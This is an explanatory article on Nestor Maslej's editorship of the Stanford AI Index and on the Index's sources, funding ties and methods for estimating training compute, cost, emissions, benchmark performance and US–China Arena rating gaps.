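# Nestor Maslej and the Stanford AI Index's measurement of AI trends

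## Nestor Maslej's role and how the AI Index is made

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It compiles statistics on research, AI performance, investment, jobs, law and public attitudes. Governments, companies and newspapers reuse its charts. Nestor Maslej, a Canadian researcher with degrees in social studies and comparative government, edited the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. Each edition is named for the year it is published, but most of its data are from the year before.

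The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), a Stanford programme that commissions a panel of experts to assess the field every few years. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham was the Index's founding director, and the first edition came out in 2017, two years before Stanford founded HAI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), by Sha Sajadieh and colleagues, is the ninth edition, as none is dated 2020. Its chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI (the Index's heading for safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and related properties), the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion.

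### From research associate to editor

Maslej grew up in Toronto, earned his bachelor's degree at Harvard in 2017 and finished an MPhil at Oxford in 2021. Before joining HAI, he worked as an analyst at several Toronto startups. His undergraduate thesis was about economic development in Eastern Europe, he said in January 2025 on *Measuring and Visualizing AI (grounding decisions in data with Nestor Maslej)*, an episode of Policy Prompt, a podcast from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. He came to AI partly because he was dissatisfied with his own relationship to social media, and he applied for the Stanford job about a year before ChatGPT came out. When he offered policymakers briefings in that early period, they replied that they had other things to worry about. After ChatGPT's release, some of them wrote back to ask whether he still had time.

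The staff and citation pages of successive editions show Maslej's role in each. He had none in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), which lists Daniel Zhang as research manager and editor-in-chief and does not name Maslej among its thirteen authors. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists Maslej as a research associate and second author, with a credit in all five chapters, while Zhang remained editor-in-chief.

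Maslej took over with Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), as research manager, editor-in-chief and first author. That edition had eight chapters, including a new one on public opinion. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, cites him as first author of the 2024 edition too. He was the speaker at Stanford HAI's *Presenting the 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), a seminar on 30 April 2025.

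Sajadieh succeeded him within the following twelve months and led the April 2026 edition. Maslej contributed to that edition as an affiliated researcher. He is listed eighth of 23 authors and is credited in five of the nine chapters: research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, economy, and policy and governance. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* still listed him as an affiliated researcher, with the job title "Research Assistant". That title is weak evidence of his role, because HAI's page for the 2025 seminar also uses it, although he was editor-in-chief at the time. It probably comes from a single profile entry that feeds both pages.

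Maslej is also a fellow at CIGI, where he writes opinion pieces on AI, and he has testified before the Canadian and Italian parliaments. The OECD's profile page, *Nestor Maslej*, lists him in the expert group on the OECD's own AI index. He was on the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which surveys the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. The report's senior advisers include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

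### From a supplier's database to a chart

The 2026 edition runs to more than 400 pages and had a staff of seven, two of them Stanford students. A team that small cannot count the world's venture deals or job adverts, so it gets most of its economic data from firms that already track them.

The figure for US private investment in AI, $285.9 billion for 2025 in the 2026 edition, is an example of how outside data reaches the Index. Two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase, record funding rounds as far as companies disclose them. Quid, a data-analysis firm, uses Capital IQ by default and fills the gaps from Crunchbase. Quid decides which companies count as AI companies by searching the descriptions of more than eight million companies for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and keeping the matches that have raised over $1.5 million in ten years.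 Its staff prepare the results. The Index's researchers then chart them and write the text, with advice from outside experts and from members of the steering committee, the group that leads the report.

Much the same holds for the other large suppliers. The appendix to Stanford HAI's 2026 edition allows a fairly clean division between what the team republishes and what it gathers itself:

| Figures in the 2026 edition | Who collects them | What decides whether something counts |
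|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | Epoch AI, a research group | Epoch AI's selection by hand |
| Private investment and newly funded companies | Quid | Quid's search terms and funding threshold |
| Job postings that ask for AI skills | Lightcast, from over 51,000 job sites | Lightcast's list of more than 300 skills |
| AI talent, hiring and migration | LinkedIn, from its members' profiles | LinkedIn's own categories of skills and jobs |
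| Use of AI in companies | McKinsey, a consultancy, from 1,993 survey responses | McKinsey's questionnaire |
| Responsible-AI papers at six conferences | Index staff | The team's keywords, with checks by people and a language model |
| AI articles in the natural sciences | Index staff, through the Web of Science database | The team's search terms |

For the conference count, staff scraped the conferences' websites or paper repositories for keywords such as "differential privacy" or "red teaming". People read the papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias". For the rest, the team checked the matches by having a large language model label each title and abstract. For the simpler count of science articles, staff ran a set of searches on 20 March 2026, less than a month before publication, and exported the yearly totals. The team wrote the queries, but the underlying records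 belong to someone else.

The team has done most of its own data collection on law. *2023 AI Index* (Maslej, 2023) reported that the team had widened its tracking of AI legislation from 25 countries in 2022 to 127 in 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on the team's ranking of countries, lists Quid as the source for investment and LinkedIn as the source for hiring and skills, while the counts of laws, national strategies and mentions in parliament are the Index's own. The editors wrote in the introductions to the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions that each had more original data than any before it. They did not say what share of the data was original, and for the economy that share is small.

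The Index's dependence on suppliers also means that it covers some countries better than others. When the Policy Prompt hosts asked about closed systems such as North Korea and Russia, Maslej acknowledged that coverage there is worse than for the United States and said that the team adds caveats where appropriate. He explained that information about who builds AI models comes largely from media and academic reports, so someone who reads mostly Western sources might miss some models. He thought the publication counts were more representative internationally.

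The staff write the text themselves, with some help from language models. Sajadieh and her team disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit drafts, and Maslej said in 2025 that he used such models for copy-editing and ideas.

### What Maslej says the Index is for

Maslej told Policy Prompt that when the Index began, people had plenty of narratives about AI but few numbers to test them with, and the Index was meant to supply baselines. He described its users as people in a boardroom, in a parliament, or "simply sitting in your living room". Stanford HAI (2025) counted 114,497 downloads of the 2025 edition by September of that year.

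His example was the sharp fall in technology shares a few days earlier, after DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a model that performed about as well as leading American ones on less hardware. Maslej had read DeepSeek's paper the week before, while preparing the 2025 edition, and had found it impressive but no reason for a sell-off. Algorithms had been growing more efficient for some time, and Elon Musk's company xAI had already come close to the leaders within about a year of starting. In his view, investors reacted to a story, and anyone who had followed the data would have been less surprised.

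This is a case for description, and Maslej did not use the Index to argue for any particular law or policy. In the same conversation, though, he argued that organisations should embrace AI now on their own terms, or they would have to do so in ten years on "substantially worse terms". No chart in the Index establishes that. He also connected one of the Index's regular findings, that industry builds most of the leading models, with "academic advocacy work" by an institution whose name is missing from the transcript, presumably HAI. The finding can be correct and still be useful to a university institute that wants support for academic research.

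Some of the AI Index's headlines are stronger than its data justify. One of the ten top takeaways in Stanford HAI's 2023 edition, the first under Maslej, reads "The world's best new scientist … AI?" and is based on three examples, from fusion research, matrix arithmetic and antibody design. Sajadieh and colleagues' 2026 statement that responsible AI "is not keeping pace" with capability has more evidence, including a rise in documented incidents from 233 to 362, but it is still a judgement about how fast safety work ought to move.

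### Funders, committee and the claim to independence

Stanford HAI (2026) describes the Index's data as "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and broadly sourced", and the editors call the project independent, but some of its backers are companies that it measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024), the web page for that year's edition, lists Google, OpenAI, Quid, the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as supporting partners. Two outside summaries of the 2026 edition, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026) and a page from jc-aiwiki, list the same five and add Infosys, an Indian technology company. OpenAI and Google also have the most notable models in the 2026 edition, with 20 and 14 respectively. Quid both supports the report and supplies its investment figures.

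The steering committee also has company ties. Of its 18 members in the 2026 edition, four are affiliated with firms that develop AI: Jack Clark with Anthropic (which makes Claude), James Manyika with Google, Juan Carlos Niebles with Salesforce, and Shoham with AI21 Labs. A fifth, Terah Lyons, works for the bank JPMorgan Chase. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) shows that all five were also on the committee for Maslej's last edition.

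Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, co-chaired the committee from 2019 to 2024 and is credited in every chapter of the 2023 edition, including the one that compares the performance of AI systems. In 2026 he was still a committee member and an author but had no chapter credit, and by November Stanford HAI had moved him to emeritus status. The committee still has a co-chair from industry, Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research, who serves with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California.

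None of this shows that anyone distorted a figure, and several findings are unwelcome to the companies concerned. The 2023 introduction, which Clark signed, warned that a small set of private firms increasingly defines AI. The co-chairs of the 2026 edition, Gil and Raymond Perrault, write that the leading laboratories disclose less than before and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Company ties, if they had any effect, more likely influenced the choice of topics and suppliers, which is much harder to check than a number.

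The Index's safeguards consist mostly of disclosure. It lists committee members' affiliations beside their names, puts raw data and charts online, and publishes search terms and the names of the people at Quid, Lightcast and LinkedIn who prepared their firms' figures. How much this helps depends on the source. Anyone with access to the Web of Science can rerun the team's search, but an outsider cannot recount LinkedIn's members from the aggregates the company releases.

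The Index comes closest to addressing conflicts of interest in the introduction to its 2026 edition. Sajadieh and colleagues observe that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data, and say this is why neutral measurement is needed. They do not mention that such organisations also fund the Index, supply it with data and sit on its committee. Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, the project's main web page, repeats the word "independent" and invites gifts, but sets out no rule on whether funders see drafts or when a committee member should stand aside. Readers therefore have to trust that the editors act independently in decisions that the raw data do not reveal, such as which supplier to use or which findings to put among the top takeaways.

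## How the Index estimates training compute, cost, data and energy

The AI Index's figures on who builds AI models and the resources used to build them start from Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. A notable model is one that set a new best result on a recognised benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), has over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or has similar historical importance. Epoch AI calls the list non-exhaustive, and Stanford HAI warns in the 2026 edition that it is not a census.

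For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China, eight from South Korea and one each from five other places. These add up to 107, although the list has only 102 models for that year, because some models count towards more than one country. A model counts towards a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there.

The counts also change after publication because Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones. In Gradient Flow's *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report*, an interview about the 2025 edition, Maslej counted 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European models for 2024. A chart in the 2026 edition shows 98 models for the same year. These revisions cast doubt on Stanford HAI's finding that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. The same chart shows 102 models for 2025, though it omits models that Epoch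 AI has not classified by type of release, which may explain the discrepancy. Epoch AI will probably add more models from 2025 anyway, so a small fall in the latest year is weak evidence of a real decline.

Companies built 93 of the 102 models on their own, universities built two, and another five were joint projects. The criteria favour companies somewhat. Few academic projects attract a million users, and in 2024 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed high training cost as a ground for inclusion. A university model from late 2025 could hardly have 1,000 citations by April 2026, so academia's share for recent years may rise a little as citations accumulate. But it would take dozens of overlooked university models to change this result much, so the count is good evidence that companies build nearly all the models that lead benchmarks or reach a mass audience, though it doesn't show who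 came up with the ideas behind them.

### Four routes to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, its staff use the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise they prefer to count the operations. For a standard language model, the rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

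Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only the parameters used.

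If the number of parameters or tokens is missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached in practice. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days for ImageGPT, an image model, on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming they ran at 30% of that speed, training took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because developers often don't report the fraction of peak speed reached, which is typically 30–50% for large runs.

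As a last resort, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curves to estimate how much compute a model with a given score needed. These estimates are useless for studying how compute affects scores because they are already based on an assumed relationship between the two, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

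Each entry on the list has a confidence grade. With 90% confidence, the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate for "Confident" entries, ten for "Likely" ones and 31 for "Speculative" ones. GPT-4 is graded "Speculative" because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four to six). The largest training run known to Epoch is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

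In the 2026 edition's overview, Stanford HAI gives a different rate, writing that the computing power "behind these models" has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Later in the chapter, this turns out to be the growth in the world's total stock of AI chips, which are also used to answer users' queries. That stock reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Over three years, a fivefold yearly rise makes a single frontier run 125 times larger, while a 3.3-fold rise makes the stock 36 times larger. If both rates held, the largest runs would have to use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer. The stock figure is inferred from revenue, company filings and analysts' reports. It covers Nvidia and Google from 2022 but other chip designers only from 2024, so some of the growth may come from wider coverage.

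### What a training run costs

Maslej is the fourth of six authors of the main study behind the Index's cost figures, which the AI Index also helped to fund. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, started from the method of the 2024 edition, which uses the price of renting chips from a cloud provider:

cloud-price cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

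This is simple, but it tends to overstate the cost for companies that own their chips or have private rental deals. The method that the study prefers treats the cost of a run as the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts:

value per chip at the start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

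The purchase cost includes each chip's share of servers and networking. The 0.14 is the rate at which chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a year-old chip keeps about 72% of its value. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the same rate in a form that suits short periods (0.14 times the natural logarithm of ten). A 90-day run therefore uses up about 8% of the hardware's starting value. Cottier and colleagues then add the cost of electricity.

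They applied this to 41 frontier models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. The cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Using cloud prices instead gave almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, but costs were about twice as high on average. When models trained on Google's own chips were excluded, costs grew by a factor of about three a year. The team had to estimate the cost of those chips because Google does not sell them.

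The estimated growth rate is much more reliable than the estimated cost of any single model, which could be wrong by a factor of three to five. The team could check very few estimates against real costs. One was its estimate for Meta's OPT-175B, whose training log implies a cost of $1.98 million. The cloud-price method gave $1.5 million and the preferred method gave $0.7 million.

For GPT-4, the estimates range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on what they include:

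| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware value lost in the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| The final run at cloud prices, adjusted for inflation | $79 million |
| Hardware value lost over the model's whole development | $90 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

The cloud-price figure comes from the 2025 edition, as reproduced in Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, though the estimate first appeared in the 2024 edition. The $800 million figure is useful for judging what it takes to enter the business, and the $40 million figure for judging what one model used up. The method can also change which model appears more expensive. At cloud prices, Google's Gemini Ultra cost $192 million, more than twice as much as GPT-4. By the preferred method, it cost $30 million, less than GPT-4, because the study assumes that Google gets its own chips for about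 $5,000 each.

For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff. Staff made up 29–49% of the total, counting equity as pay, while hardware made up 47–64% and energy only 2–6%. The staff figure involves a lot of guesswork because the team inferred from contributor lists how much of their time people had spent on each model. The team also assumed that full development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. That range may be too low. Briefly's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* reports a later finding by Epoch AI that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion research budget, although that budget also pays for basic research.

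Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The calculation starts from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023. Growth of 2.4 times a year for 3.8 years multiplies that cost by about 28, to $1.1 billion. Using the low and high ends of the interval around the growth rate gives $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion.

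Grok 4, from July 2025, is the best available test of that projection. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million to train, or about $2 per chip-hour. The trend would have reached about $300 million by then under the preferred method and $650 million at cloud prices. So costs seem to have risen at least roughly as fast as the study projected. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected them to rise faster. He said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

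The 2026 edition's sections on models, computing, data centres and energy give no dollar estimate for any training run, so they cannot be used to check the projection for 2026. The 2025 edition still gave training costs, such as $107 million for xAI's Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280 fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent* (2025). The 2026 sections do include a chart of the cost of GPU computation, which has fallen by more than 99% since 2006. The compute used to train leading models has grown far more than prices have fallen, so the chart alone could give the false impression that training them is getting cheaper.

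Maslej has drawn attention to both trends. In the cost paper, he and his co-authors warn that only a few large companies and governments can afford to work at the frontier, which could exclude perspectives from academia and wider society. They add that a small number of developers might find it easier to coordinate on responsible development, but with less public oversight. Speaking to Gradient Flow in 2025, he emphasised that small models had improved and that using a model of a given quality had become much cheaper. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini had passed that score with about four billion. Universities can therefore afford more of what was recently the state of the art, even as the current state of the art becomes less affordable to them.

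### Will developers run out of data?

Maslej told Gradient Flow that researchers are 80% confident that developers will exhaust the accessible high-quality training data between 2026 and 2032, a projection that comes from Epoch AI. One possible remedy is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. The Index's assessment of it has changed from edition to edition.

The 2024 edition cited research in which models deteriorated badly when synthetic data replaced real data. By 2025 there was evidence that models need not deteriorate if their training still includes real data, although adding synthetic data did not reliably improve them. Maslej said that year that synthetic data can supplement real data but not replace them. He saw health and science as partial exceptions, possibly because real data are scarce there.

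Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that the effect of synthetic data depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, when a model learns from a large general collection of text, mixing synthetic data with real data can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained only on real data. Training on synthetic data alone has worked only for small models and narrow tasks. In post-training, when developers refine the model for particular uses, synthetic data improves results.

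The Index has gone from warning about synthetic data to describing where it helps, which is roughly how the research has moved. Its statement that there is "no definitive evidence" that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training is harder to interpret, because the companies with the most experience of this publish little about their data.

Stanford HAI also argues that better data can substitute for more data, but it overstates its case. It writes that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to Grok 4's with about a ninetieth of the parameters, through "pruning, deduplication, and curation alone". Olmo 3 scores 78.1% and Grok 4 scores 92.7% on the high-school mathematics competition that the chapter charts as its example. According to the chapter, the developers also changed the order and stages of training,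 so data selection was not the only cause.

### Energy and emissions

Carbon emissions from training are among the few figures in this chapter that the Index team calculates itself. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 588 tons for GPT-3, 5,184 for GPT-4 and 8,930 for Llama 3.1 405B. The 2026 edition adds 72,816 tons for Grok 4 and includes that figure in its top takeaways.

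The team enters the type of chip, the chip-hours, the cloud provider and the region into an online calculator from 2019. According to the appendix to the 2026 edition, the team enters the A100, an older Nvidia chip, in place of the H100, and infers the region from where the developer's staff work. The calculation leaves out hardware manufacturing, idle machines and everything that happens after training.

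The appendix does not list the inputs for Grok 4, but one can work out what they probably were. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours. An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts, which over 246 million hours comes to 98.4 gigawatt-hours. Dividing 72,816 tons by this gives exactly 0.74 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and such a round result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

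If that is right, the Index's figure is too low, because an H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Correcting this alone would raise the total to about 127,000 tons. Epoch AI, whose power estimates also include the rest of the server and cooling, puts the electricity at 310 GWh and the emissions at 150,000 tons, about twice the Index's figure. The Index apparently assumed dirtier electricity, which makes the gap smaller than it would otherwise be. Both estimates depend on Epoch AI's assumption about how much more computing xAI used for Grok 4 than for Grok 3, which is too uncertain to justify a figure as precise as 72,816 tons.

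Few developers publish their own emissions figures. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the French company Mistral's figure of 20,400 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for its model Large 2. That total covers training and 18 months of use, and includes items such as the manufacture of developers' laptops, so it is not comparable with the Index's numbers.

Training also accounts for a shrinking share of AI's energy use. Stanford HAI notes that answering queries can use more energy within months than training did. It puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. This figure is the rated power of the chips sold, multiplied by about 2.5 to account for cooling, networking and other equipment. The equipment could draw this much power, but it probably uses less. For the end of 2024, the same series gives 13.5 gigawatts, while another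 study in the same chapter estimates demand at 9.4. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* finds that the power required for frontier training runs doubles every year. Compute grows about twice as fast because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer.

### What survives when developers disclose less

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of their largest models. Of the 102 notable models of 2025, 81 came without their training code and only four came with open-source code. A year earlier, Maslej had told Gradient Flow that developers were becoming more transparent, citing Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index.

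The count of notable models remains reliable when developers withhold details, since it only requires that people know a model exists. Data on parameters are less reliable. The chart has stayed near one trillion for three years, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that this probably understates the real growth. The reliability of training compute estimates is somewhere in between. Stanford HAI points out that outsiders can estimate compute without the developer's help, but without parameter and token counts they cannot count operations and must rely on reports about hardware or on benchmark scores, which are much less exact. This also weakens comparisons between countries, and Stanford HAI says that it cannot fully substantiate its finding that American models use more compute than Chinese ones.

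Long-run trends are more reliable than single estimates. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises about 3,000 times in five years, so even a 31-fold error in one model's estimate hardly changes the slope. This holds only if the errors are independent, and they may not be. Epoch AI, for example, estimated Grok 4's compute by assuming how much its developer had scaled up from the previous model. Estimates made this way partly assume the trend they are used to measure.

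Single estimates matter most in regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B would exceed that threshold even if the estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 were three times too high. If the same estimate were graded "Speculative", the true figure could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 10^27, and a regulator could not tell whether the model exceeded the threshold.

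Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose rules for such thresholds. They cite the cost paper that Maslej co-wrote to argue that developers should be free to submit reasonable estimates when they cannot get exact figures, for example when they have bought access to another company's model. They also want itemised reports, because a developer can make a model look cheap by omitting costs. Their example is the $6 million often quoted for DeepSeek-V3, which excludes the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model that helped to produce it. Casper and colleagues' own definition of development excludes staff and hardware purchases, so it would not count the $800 million of hardware behind GPT-4.

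## How the Index measures capability and safety

Training compute measures what goes into a model. To measure what comes out, the Index relies mostly on benchmarks. For each one, the team takes the best score that any model reached in a given year and divides it by a human baseline, the score of people on the same test:

performance relative to people = best model score ÷ human score

The team expresses scores as a percentage of human performance, which lets it put very different tests on one chart. The main chart in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition includes eleven of them, from image classification to software engineering. A value of 105% means the best model scored 5% higher than people.

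### What a percentage of human performance leaves out

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. In the same chapter, the best models fixed only about 77% of the problems, so the baseline is probably not much higher. Stanford HAI gives no baseline figure beside the chart or the scores, and it is unclear what one would mean, because programmers had already fixed every problem in the benchmark. The ratio is good evidence that coding models improved a lot in a year, though it is only weak evidence that they now match programmers.

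The people behind the baselines also differ from test to test. Dividing the scores in the 2026 edition gives these ratios:

| Benchmark | Best model | People | Ratio | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 93.0% | 81.2% | 115% | Experts who checked the questions |
| LongBench v2 (very long texts) | 57.7% | 53.7% | 107% | Experts with a 15-minute limit |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | 88.2% | 88.6% | 100% | The best human expert |
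| OSWorld (tasks on a real computer) | 66.3% | 72.4% | 92% | Computer science students |
| ClockBench (analog clocks) | 50.6% | 90.1% | 56% | People shown the same clocks |

Whether a model is above "human level" can therefore depend on whether the benchmark compares it with the best expert or a typical one, and on how much time the benchmark allows. A model can also score close to the human baseline and still fail many tasks. The best OSWorld agent gets 92% of the students' score but fails a third of the tasks.

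The chart uses the best score on each test, so no single system necessarily has all of these abilities. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that people rated highest in March 2026, read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 50.6% (50.1% in the edition's top takeaways). When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. Another group of researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images, and the models improved on familiar designs but not on photographs or unusual clock faces.

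### Science and medicine

The choice of baseline matters even more in medicine. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a system of cooperating AI agents, solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while physicians solved 20%. But the physicians had to work without their usual tools, so their score is weak evidence of how they would do in a hospital.

Published cases also differ from real patients. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. These figures show a weakness in the research, not how well the models work. Regulation doesn't make up for the lack of clinical data. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised 258 AI medical devices in 2025, mostly by routes that require no new clinical trials, and of the devices with clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from randomised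 trials. The evidence from everyday practice is better for software that writes up patient visits. Physicians at several hospital systems reported spending less time on notes, and the largest reported reduction was 83%.

The results in science are just as uneven. Leading models have higher average scores than human chemists on ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, but score below 20% at replicating astrophysics research. In biology, small specialised models can beat much larger ones. GPN-Star, with 200 million parameters, did better than the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 on several tests of predicting the effects of genetic variants. Laboratory experiments are a harder test. In a 2025 contest to design proteins that attach to a target on the Nipah virus, 99 of more than a thousand designs attached, but none neutralised the virus.

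### Saturation and harder tests

Maslej told Gradient Flow in 2025 that scores on benchmarks that had seemed hard in 2023 rose by 20 to 60 percentage points in a year. He said that researchers build a harder test when models score near the maximum on an existing one. He gave three examples of tests that were still hard for the best systems: a new set of puzzles from ARC, FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI) and Humanity's Last Exam, which has questions from dozens of academic subjects.

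AI has since become much better at all three. By February 2026, the best score on the second version of the ARC puzzles was 84.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. By the end of that year the best score was 31.3%, and Stanford HAI wrote in April 2026 that the benchmark "is designed to stay difficult". In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had revised the test in the meantime, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

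Maslej was right about the pattern, but it now moves too fast for a yearly report to track. Tier 4 took 14 months to saturate, and it went from one-third solved to saturated between two editions of the Index.

Saturated tests also make models look more alike than they are. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one percentage point apart on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and nine points apart on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. By early 2026 the top 15 models were within about four points of one another on MMLU-Pro too. Yet on IMO-ProofBench, which requires full mathematical proofs, scores ranged from 7.1% to 91.9%. Tests that have become too easy probably explain some of the "convergence" of leading models that the 2026 edition reports.

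Maslej also objected that academic benchmarks reveal little about whether a model is useful to a business. He argued that a company learns little from a score of 97% on eighth-grade mathematics and should test models on its own work, taking speed and cost into account. The 2026 edition includes several tests closer to such work. The best model scored 63.3% on one that imitates the tasks of a junior financial analyst.

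### Errors, contamination and developers' own scores

Benchmark questions can be wrong. Stanford HAI reports "error rates up to 42%" on widely used benchmarks, citing research by Truong and colleagues. The 42% is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the error rate for the whole test is probably much lower. The chart labels the figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of true errors among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. Leading models also score well over 90% on GSM8K, which would hardly be possible if almost half of its questions were invalid.

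Scores can also be too high because a model's training data include the test questions, a problem called contamination. MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, reduces this risk by testing models on new competitions soon after they take place. Developers can tune their models to a ranking as well. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using special versions of Llama 4 to rise in a ranking and said it might have trained on test questions, which Meta disputed.

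The Index takes some of its scores from developers and assumes they are accurate, although it acknowledges in the same chapter that independent tests sometimes give lower results. That chapter includes two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified: at least 77.2% in its timeline of new models, and 71.4% on a public leaderboard that runs every model with the same supporting software. The difference is almost as large as the gap between first and tenth place on that leaderboard. Developers can choose the set-up that suits their model best, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated.

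### What a lead of 2.7% means

Stanford HAI reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), the institute's own summary of the edition, repeats the figure under the heading "The Lead Evaporates".

The percentage compares ratings on Arena, a website where people see two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464. But that percentage has no fixed meaning, because the scale, which resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, has an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing anything about the models. Only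 the difference in points matters:

chance that voters prefer the leading model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead in points ÷ 400))

The same formula applies to the Index's comparison of closed and open-weight models, which also uses Arena ratings:

| Comparison | Lead in points | Lead as the Index gives it | Chance that voters prefer the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| US over China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
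| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed over open, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Closed over open, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

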